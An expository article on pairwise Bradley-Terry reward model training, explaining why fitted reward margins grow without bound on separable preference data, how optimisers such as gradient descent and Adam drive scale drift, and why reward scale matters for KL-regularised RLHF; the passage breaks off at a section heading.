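# Unbounded reward margins and scale drift in pairwise reward model training

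## How pairwise reward models are trained and what their scores mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher for responses people prefer. Developers of language models use these scores as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for tasks in which good behaviour is easier to recognise than to specify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

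Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better response in each pair but doesn't score either one. The order of the model's scores therefore comes from the annotators' choices, but their size depends partly on how long training ran and how the network is built. If the network can rank the training pairs almost without error, the usual training loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen. The typical spread of the scores, or reward scale, can then drift between checkpoints or training runs even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. How much this matters depends on how developers use the scores.

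### From comparisons to a loss

Preference data consist of triplets of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small linear layer, the scalar head, to a pretrained language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token into one number, r(x, y). The network scores the two responses separately, and the loss uses only the difference between the scores, the reward margin Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

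The link from margin to preference comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and dividing through turns this into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training then proceeds by maximum likelihood, meaning that the optimiser looks for the network weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. This amounts to minimising the average over all triplets of

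−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

usually, Lambert notes, in a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the share of annotators who pick the first response is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. If the difference follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older model from 1927, which has a slightly different curve.

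Read backwards, the formula makes the margin a log-odds: Δ is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers y⁺.

| Reward margin Δ | Odds in favour | Predicted preference | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The curve is very flat at the top, so even under ideal conditions preference data provide little information about the exact size of a large margin. Raising the predicted preference from 99.3% to 99.8% requires increasing the margin from 5 to about 6.2, while a rise of half a percentage point near 50% requires an increase of only 0.02. The same effect appears in the error bound of Sun and colleagues, where the error in a margin is proportional to the error in the probability p, divided by p(1 − p). They conclude that annotators should compare responses of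 fairly similar quality.

### An arbitrary offset and a meaningful scale

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change Δ, so it doesn't change any prediction. The constant can also differ between prompts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the score leaves every preference probability unchanged. A response that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a response to a different prompt that scores 2. Researchers who want comparable numbers fix the offset by convention. For instance, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the language model's average score before optimisation was zero. The offsets are also constrained if annotators compare responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons,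 because these comparisons depend on the difference between the prompts' offsets. With enough of them, only one overall constant remains arbitrary.

Multiplying every score by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the model's predictions. Doubling the scores turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 2 and raises the predicted preference probability from 73% to 88%, which can be checked against annotators' choices. The unit of the scale is therefore the noise in those choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one in which logistic noise has an adjustable scale s; setting s = 1 gives the familiar formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the reward difference by the noise scale, then applies the logistic function to get the preference probability. Doubling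 both the rewards and the noise scale leaves this probability unchanged. A margin of 2 thus means that the two responses differ by twice the noise scale, and a reward model can learn this only from how often annotators contradict the ranking.

A single pair makes this concrete. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 75 prefer A. With Δ for the score of A minus that of B, the average loss is

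−0.75 log σ(Δ) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ).

When 75 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the average loss has slope σ(Δ) − 0.75 with respect to the margin Δ. The slope is zero at Δ = log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Increasing Δ further raises the loss on the 25 dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the 75 agreeing ones. If only one annotator judges the pair and picks A, the loss is −log σ(Δ), with slope σ(Δ) − 1. This slope is negative at every finite Δ, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. This can happen even when both sets of labels come from the same population of annotators, because a single label cannot show that annotators disagree.

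In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast. They asked which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal how far apart the rewards are (cardinal information). Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, which stays the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on the data being infinite.

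Real preference datasets are much closer to the single-annotator case than to the hundred-annotator case. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives a disagreement rate of 25% in real preference annotation. But a given response typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues stress, so individual pairs don't show the disagreement. The network can recover it only by pooling similar pairs. If it gives many such pairs similar margins, and a quarter of their labels go the other way, those pairs together act like the hundred annotators.

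Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preference frequency and the predicted one. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. Minimising the loss over the whole population therefore brings the predictions as close to the true frequencies as the model allows. But in a finite dataset with one label per pair, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and a network flexible enough to tell the pairs apart can fit those values instead of the true frequencies.

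### How the next stage uses the scores

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy and write as π. Maximising the score alone would let the policy wander anywhere the reward model happens to give high numbers, so the standard objective charges it for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy π_ref:

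maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy π_ref, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's responses.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. For one prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns it into the minimisation of the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the constant that makes the following a proper probability distribution:

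π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score.

For two responses to one prompt, the odds of generating the first over the second equal the reference policy's odds times exp(Δ/β), with Δ now the difference between their scores. The per-prompt offset cancels, an invariance on which a proof in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also relies. The scale does not cancel. At β = 1, the margin of log 3 from the example above triples the odds. If training had inflated the margin on that same pair to 5, the factor would be 148. (Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.)

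Because the reward model is only an estimate, researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which is the learned score that the policy is trained to maximise, from the gold reward, which is a trusted score that stands in for real preferences because those are too expensive to measure at every step. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as gold to label 100,000 comparisons, then used most of those comparisons to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

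In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels always matched the gold ranking and carried no direct information about the size of the score differences. Gao and colleagues judged the labels miscalibrated for this reason, and afterwards rescaled the proxies' outputs to fit a validation set of soft labels, which record a probability instead of just a choice.

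### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the scale of the scores does not matter, because a reward model is meant to find good responses and only needs to rank them correctly to do so. They compare reward models to neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though their confidence estimates are too high. The property they require, which they call order consistency, is that the learned difference r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂) has the same sign as the true difference for any two prompt-response pairs. A reward model with this property is an increasing transformation of the true reward. They also show that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will, with high probability, agree with the true order.

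On this view, the Bradley-Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues' alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes each response alone, predicts whether it won its comparison, and uses the log-odds as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with six base models, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues evaluated every run by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n responses (here 500) and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, because reinforcement learning on that many reward models would have required too much computation.

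The argument is correct for best-of-n sampling, because the highest-scoring response stays the highest under any increasing transformation of the scores. It also holds for methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. *BOND* (2024) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) both build their objectives from a response's rank among samples from the reference policy, and both present the resulting invariance as an advantage over standard RLHF.

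Standard RLHF maximises average reward, though, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 2, and one that alternates between the worst and the best averages 1.5. If the top score rises from 3 to 10, the order of the responses stays the same, but the second policy now averages 5 and is preferred. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, shifting and positive rescaling are the only transformations of the total reward that preserve preferences between such lotteries. Order consistency also allows any other transformation that keeps the responses in the same order.

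The distances between scores also affect how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms common in RLHF. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which is the spread of scores over the responses the policy is likely to give. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives the likely responses almost the same score, and a much less accurate model can do better. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies this variance by c², but the paper's experiments used normalised scores, as is common practice, so their results concern the relative spacing of scores more than the overall scale.

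Multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant is a milder change than applying an arbitrary increasing transformation, and it may have very little effect without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues, who set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero in most of their runs, expected their rescaling to have no effect on best-of-n sampling. They also expected it to have probably no effect on reinforcement learning, because they used the Adam optimiser, which is insensitive to the scale of the loss. This reasoning no longer holds when β is above zero, because the multiplier then changes the optimal policy.

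## Why maximum likelihood has no finite answer on separable comparisons

When an annotator has judged a pair only once, the loss log(1 + e^(−Δ)) has no minimum. It is positive at every finite margin Δ but less than e^(−Δ), so it approaches 0 as Δ grows.

The maximum likelihood estimate does not exist in such a case. More comparisons don't necessarily help, because whether it exists depends on which items have beaten which others.

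### One-sided splits

Suppose that every item has its own free score and that any set of pairs may have been compared. A finite maximum likelihood estimate, unique up to an arbitrary offset, exists if and only if, for every division of the items into two non-empty groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins, in which each item beat the next, must lead from any item to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) credits Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with this condition.

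To see why the condition is necessary, take a split in which group A won every comparison with group B, and add the same amount t to every score in A. Margins within each group stay the same, and so does the loss on those comparisons. Every margin across the split grows by t, which lowers the loss. A larger t is therefore always better, and no finite set of scores minimises the total. (If the two groups never met, t has no effect on the loss, and any gap between them fits equally well.)

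The condition is also sufficient for a finite minimum. If no split is one-sided and the scores spread out without limit, an ever-wider gap must open somewhere in the ranking. Some item below the gap has beaten an item above it, and the loss on that comparison is at least the width of the gap. The total loss therefore rises without limit, so its minimum lies at finite scores. The minimum is unique because the loss is strictly convex once the offset is fixed, as Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026).

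The condition fails if any item has never lost or never won. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, cites the 2008 season of the American National Football League, in which the Detroit Lions lost every game. But the condition can also fail when every item has both won and lost. In one of Yan's examples, item 1 beat item 2 in two of three comparisons, item 4 beat item 3 in two of three, and item 1 beat item 4 in the only other comparison. The condition fails here because neither item 1 nor item 2 has ever lost to item 3 or item 4.

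Yan made the estimates finite by adding a small number ε of fictitious wins to each item in every compared pair, and then reduced ε. The margin between items 1 and 2 settled near log 2 ≈ 0.69, the value for a two-thirds win rate. The margin between items 1 and 4 was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 4.6 at ε = 0.01 and 6.9 at ε = 0.001, and it keeps growing as ε shrinks.

Some margins can thus be finite while others in the same dataset are not. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a rule for which margins are finite. If chains of wins lead both ways between two items, the fitted margin is finite. If a chain leads only from i to j, the fitted probability that i beats j is exactly 1. If no chain leads either way, the probability is arbitrary, because every value fits the data equally well.

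Bong and Rinaldo also prove when random results are likely to satisfy the condition. With d items and n comparisons, it fails with probability at most 2/√d if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is at least 2 log d / n. This eigenvalue measures how well the comparisons connect the items, and it is zero if they leave the items in disconnected groups. Each comparison has weight p(1 − p) in the matrix, where p is the true preference probability. A comparison between items with a true margin of 5 has about 1/38 of the weight of a comparison between equals, because the weaker item rarely wins.

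### Scores computed from features

The simplest reward model computes a score w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response and w is a list of weights. The margin is w · z, with z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), so fitting the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression on these differences.

For logistic regression, Albert and Anderson (1984) distinguished three situations, which Candès and Sur (2018) summarise in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*:

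- Under complete separation, some w gives every pair a positive margin.
- Under quasi-complete separation, the best that any w can do is to give some pairs a positive margin and the others a margin of exactly zero.
- Under overlap, every non-zero w ranks at least one pair the wrong way.

Comparisons are called separable if some setting of the model ranks all of them correctly. If the weights w do this, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss, and scaling w up further lowers the loss again. The ranking of the responses never changes, but the loss keeps falling, so no finite w minimizes it. This holds however complicated the reward model's network is, because its scalar head is linear and scaling the head's weights scales every margin. A finite estimate exists only when the comparisons overlap, so that no w separates them.

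Yan's four-item example is a case of quasi-complete separation. The loss can't fall to zero, because items 1 and 2 have each beaten the other, but the margin between the two groups still diverges. A training loss well above zero therefore doesn't prove that all the margins have finite optimal values.

### Why preference data are easy to separate

The Bradley-Terry model works well for ranking chatbots, where a few competitors meet very often. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model on average. In reward modelling, the competitors are individual responses. A dataset with N responses typically has N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. A dataset of a million responses would have 500,000 comparisons, while estimating the scores would take roughly 14 million,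 up to a constant factor.

If every response has its own free score, such a dataset splits into isolated pairs. The preferred response in each pair never loses, so maximum likelihood pushes every margin to infinity, and the gap between responses from different pairs is arbitrary. Longer rankings from one person don't make the margins finite. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses PRISM, a preference dataset in which users saw 3.75 responses on average in the first turn of a conversation. A user who ranks four responses supplies six pairs, but the top-ranked response still never loses.

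Only the shared parameters of the network tie the scores together. Sun and colleagues compare this to how sports analysts rate a new team before it has played, using features such as its line-up or funding. Whether the optimum is finite then depends on whether the network can tell apart similar pairs with opposite labels.

### Noisy labels and large feature spaces

With enough features, a model can fit any labels. If the difference vectors z are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, some weight vector w satisfies w · z = 1 for every pair. This w gives the chosen response a margin of 1 in every pair, so the data are separable even if the annotators chose at random.

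In fact about half as many features are enough. Cover proved that for n random labels and p features, under some conditions on how the features are distributed, the data almost certainly overlap when p/n is below 1/2 and are almost certainly separable when it is above 1/2, provided that both numbers are large. Candès and Sur extended this to labels that depend on the features. They assumed Gaussian features and labels drawn from a logistic model, and let p and n grow with their ratio approaching a constant κ. For a model without an intercept, which is the relevant case for preference pairs because swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of z, the threshold is

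h(γ) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²].

Here γ is the standard deviation of the true margins, Z is a standard normal variable, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. V is the product YX, where X is another standard normal variable and Y is +1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise. The probability that a finite estimate exists tends to 0 if κ > h(γ) and to 1 if κ < h(γ).

At γ = 0 the labels are pure noise, so V is normal and independent of Z. The expectation then equals (1 + t²)/2, and its minimum is Cover's 1/2. As γ grows, the threshold falls towards 0. When choices follow the true scores more closely, it takes fewer additional features to explain the exceptions, and without any exceptions the true weights themselves separate the data. The switch is also sharp, and in Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 observations and balanced random labels, a finite estimate existed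 in every run with p/n below 0.5. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to many other models for binary outcomes.

For a reward model, the theorem applies most directly to a scalar head trained on a frozen language model. A head on a 4,096-dimensional representation has 4,096 weights, so it could separate up to about 8,000 randomly labelled pairs, and more if the labels are partly predictable. Many preference datasets are much larger than that. But developers usually train the network beneath the head as well, and the theorem does not apply in that case because the features adapt to the labels.

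Measurements of memory capacity give a rough idea of what a whole network can fit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure for random labels, about 0.78 bits per parameter. A binary preference label carries at most one bit, so at the lower figure a network of about 175,000 parameters could store the labels for all 137,000 pairs in Community, the larger of Verhoeven and colleagues' two datasets. They built their reward model on a language model with about a billion parameters, but trained only a small set of added weights. Capacity is an upper limit, and a single pass over the data may leave much of it unused.

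Studies suggest that trained reward models come close to separating their training data. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same model on 25 random subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. For most pairs, the model gave the recorded choice a high probability when the pair was in the training data. It also did so for most pairs when they were held out, so much of the fit came from general patterns. *Command A* (2025), which describes the language model of that name, reports that its developers' reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that preference data from every kind of annotation source contains erroneous labels, and that reward models tend to memorise these too.

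Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the model fit training pairs better when users' preferences were stronger, but preference strength predicted its performance on held-out pairs much less well. They conclude that the model lowers its overall loss by enlarging margins on easy pairs, where it can do so safely. The PRISM result is weaker evidence for this because the training loss included users' stated preference strength. The pattern was similar for Community, where they inferred preference strength from other users' annotations and left it out of the loss.

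### When one or two labels set the scale

Almost separable data have a finite optimum, but it depends on very few labels. If k of n annotators contradict the majority on a pair, the best margin is log((n − k)/k). The same formula applies to n different pairs that the network can't tell apart.

| Dissenting labels | Best margin, 100 comparisons | Best margin, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite |
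| 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

With 99 wins in 100, the margin is log 99 ≈ 4.6. It would be 3.9 with two dissenting labels and infinite with none. The standard error of the estimate is √(1/99 + 1/1) ≈ 1.0. With 999 wins in 1,000, the margin is 6.9, but the standard error is still about 1.0 despite ten times as many comparisons, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the single dissenting label.

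Chance alone can determine whether the estimated margin is finite or infinite. If 99% of a population prefers response A, a sample of 100 annotators will be unanimous with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and will contain exactly one dissenter with about the same probability. Two samples from this population can therefore easily give margins of 4.6 and infinity. Removing a few contradictory labels while cleaning a dataset can also make a finite margin infinite.

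### A rare comparison with an infinite margin

An infinite margin can also favor the worse option. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times and options 1 and 3 once. Option 1 should win about 731 of the thousand comparisons, so options 1 and 2 each beat the other many times, and the fitted margin between them is close to its true value of 1. Option 3 has only one result, so the split between it and the other two is one-sided whichever option wins.

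Option 1 beats option 3 in their single comparison with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. Its fitted score is then infinitely higher than option 3's, although the true margin is only 1. With probability 0.27 option 3 wins instead, and its fitted score is then infinitely higher than the other two, despite the thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2. A policy that picks the highest score then gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

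Zhu and colleagues turned the example into a theorem about the population loss (the average loss on new comparisons drawn from the true distribution). For every sample size n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the population loss of the maximum likelihood estimate exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any given constant. To prove this, they let each comparison involve options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise. Options 1 and 3 are then compared exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and option 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. Multiplying these bounds gives just over 0.09.

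This bound is conservative for the loss. If option 1 wins the single comparison, the fitted margin is infinite in the right direction, but option 3 still wins 27% of new comparisons between the two, and each of those adds an unbounded loss. The population loss is therefore unbounded whenever the rare pair appears exactly once, which has a probability of at least 0.36.

The theorem depends on a pair that gets rarer as the dataset grows, so that its expected number of comparisons stays at one. Zhu and colleagues note that the estimate converges to the true rewards as n increases if the sampling frequencies are fixed. In preference data, however, new comparisons usually bring new responses. More importantly, each option in the example has its own free score, whereas a reward model can estimate the score of a rarely compared response from similar ones.

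Zhu and colleagues also tested neural reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that a 6-billion-parameter reward model had labelled with Bradley-Terry noise. With ordinary maximum likelihood, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the training data. They attribute this to rarely covered comparisons and counter it by gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predictions. On one of their two datasets, test accuracy also fell noticeably, so the rising loss there came partly from wrong orderings and not only from oversized margins.

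## How training enlarges the margins and where the growth sits

A trained model's margins are finite even when the best margin is infinite, because training stops after a limited number of steps. Their final size depends on how fast they grow.

### The growth of one margin

Suppose that a pair has one label and that the optimiser can adjust its margin Δ directly, starting from zero. The loss log(1 + e^(−Δ)) has slope −σ(−Δ), where σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ) is the predicted probability of the opposite choice. Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes Δ at a rate equal to the negative slope:

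dΔ/dt = 1 / (1 + e^Δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from Δ = 0 at t = 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1.

Training time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. When Δ is large, e^Δ is much larger than Δ, so Δ is close to log t.

| Training time t | Margin Δ | Predicted preference | Gradient size σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.10 |
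| 100 | 4.6 | 99.0% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

Every tenfold increase in training time adds about log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the margin. The margin never stops growing, but it slows so much that reaching 20 would take a training time of about 485 million. Raising the learning rate has the same effect as adding steps, so two developers who train on identical data with different schedules can end up with different reward scales.

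Contradictory labels eventually stop the growth. If 25 of 100 annotators disagree with the majority, the margin is close to its optimum of 1.10 by t = 20. If only one disagrees, the optimum is 4.6, and the margin is 2.1 at t = 10 and 4.1 at t = 100. A unanimous pair has similar margins at those times, 2.2 and 4.6. The two cases clearly separate only much later, and at t = 10,000 the margin is 4.6 with one dissenter and 9.2 with none. In a short run, training length therefore limits the margin in both cases, even though only the pair with a dissenter has a finite optimum.

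### Many pairs with shared weights

In a linear reward model, every margin w · z depends on the same weights w, so the margins cannot grow independently. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens in this case. They proved that if the data are separable and the step size is fixed and small enough, gradient descent from any starting point follows

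w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t now counts steps. The vector ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a reward margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The length of w therefore goes to infinity, while its direction converges to that of ŵ.

This limiting direction has the largest geometric margin, meaning its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest difference vector z. If that distance is γ, ŵ has length 1/γ and the weights grow roughly as (log t)/γ, so they grow faster when some pairs are hard to separate.

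This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once all margins are large, each pair's gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−Δ), so a pair with a margin of 3 has about seven times the influence of a pair with a margin of 5 and an equally long difference vector z. The pairs with the smallest margins dominate the updates, and the weights become a combination of only those pairs' difference vectors, which is the condition that defines the direction with the largest geometric margin. Researchers call this the implicit bias of gradient descent, because the loss contains no term for the geometric margin.

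For a reward model, the theorem implies that margins grow at different rates for different pairs. The pairs closest to the boundary have margins of about log t, while a pair with ŵ · z = 3 has a margin of about 3 log t. The factor of 3 comes from the pair's position in feature space and doesn't necessarily reflect a stronger preference.

The training loss, the length of w and the direction of w change at very different speeds. The loss falls as 1/t, but for almost every dataset the direction approaches its limit only as 1/log t. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) gives bounds that hold at every moment of training, for gradient flow on the closely related loss e^(−Δ). If no difference vector is longer than 1 and the initial loss is L₀, the length of w at time t is at least log(1/L₀ + γ²t). In Bao's simulations, the direction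 came close to its limit early, while the length kept growing slowly. So late in training, the scale of the scores can change considerably while their order hardly changes.

### What changes with Adam and with deep networks

The margins grow logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as they grow. An optimiser that compensates for this can increase them much faster. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for the loss e^(−Δ), dividing the step by the size of the gradient improves the convergence rate of the geometric margin from 1/log t to (log t)/√t.

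Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does something similar for each weight separately. It divides the step by a running average of the weight's recent gradient sizes, plus a small stability constant. While the gradient stays well above this constant, the weight moves by about the learning rate at every step, even as the gradient shrinks. In an idealised version of the one-margin example, learning rates that add up to 15 over training produce a margin of 15 with Adam but only 2.6 with gradient descent.

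Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, analysed when this fast phase ends for Adam run on the full dataset with decreasing step sizes. The weights first grow to a length of order log(1/c), where c is the stability constant. The gradients are then so small that c dominates the denominator, so the steps become proportional to the gradient and logarithmic growth begins. In PyTorch, c defaults to 10⁻⁸, and in the one-margin example the gradient falls to that level at a margin of 18.4. Adam can therefore produce extremely large margins before the logistic loss slows their growth, provided that the total of its steps is large enough.

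The direction of w also differs between Adam and gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises the smallest margin relative to the largest single weight rather than the length of w. With a positive stability constant c, Adam eventually turns towards the same direction as gradient descent, but Fan and Szepesvári showed that the number of steps this takes grows as a power of 1/c, or exponentially if the step size falls as 1/t. Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the gradient-descent direction.

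For deep networks, the best-developed theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) shows that a smoothed version of the normalised margin (the smallest margin adjusted for the size of the parameters) never decreases once the loss is small enough. The parameters still grow without limit, but even a small increase in them can change the scores a lot. If L = 10, making all parameters about 7% larger doubles every margin.

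Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, cautions that these results don't cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are used in the language models behind most reward models. Soudry and colleagues' theorem still applies to the scalar head if the hidden states stop changing and remain separable. If the network beneath the head keeps training, the theory doesn't determine which layers will grow.

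### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy holds

Larger margins lower the loss on correctly ranked pairs and raise it on incorrectly ranked ones. Suppose that a reward model ranks 75% of new pairs correctly and gives every pair a margin of size M, positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong. Changing M leaves the accuracy at 75% but changes the average loss, which depends on M exactly as it did for the 100 annotators of whom 75 preferred response A. The loss is lowest at M ≈ 1.10, where it equals 0.56. It rises to 0.69 at M = 2.4, about the same as predicting 50% for every pair, and to 1.26 at M = 5.

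Soudry and colleagues point out that if the limiting direction of the weights misranks even one held-out example, the loss on that example and the total held-out loss both grow slowly, in proportion to log t, where t is the number of training steps. They illustrated this with an image classifier trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes over the training data. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, even though its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Over the same period, the length of its last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5.

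They recommend using validation error to decide when to stop training and ignoring the rising loss, which they attribute to larger weights and not to a worse model. This is reasonable for a classifier, and for a reward model that developers use only for best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, the size of the scores affects the trained policy, so a rising held-out loss is a useful warning even when accuracy is stable.

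Accuracy on new examples can also fall with longer training. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, assumed that new examples are separable too, with a geometric margin of γ. He proved that after T steps on m training examples, the error rate on new examples is at most of order 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), up to logarithmic factors, a bound that never gets worse with longer training. But preference data are noisy, and a network may separate the training pairs only because it has enough parameters to fit the noise.

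*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied this noisy case, with Gaussian features and labels drawn from a logistic model. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the loss and error rate on new data were low at a suitable stopping time and rose as the model began to fit every training label. The paper proved that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time recovers the true probabilities as the dataset grows, whereas the loss on new data is unbounded if training continues to convergence. The stopping time in the proof depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

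Early stopping works much like an explicit penalty on the squared length of the weights. For each stopping time, Wu and colleagues found a penalty strength that gives a similar solution. The angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415. Because this range is fairly wide, two methods with similar rankings can still have noticeably different reward scales.

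### Why reward models train for one epoch

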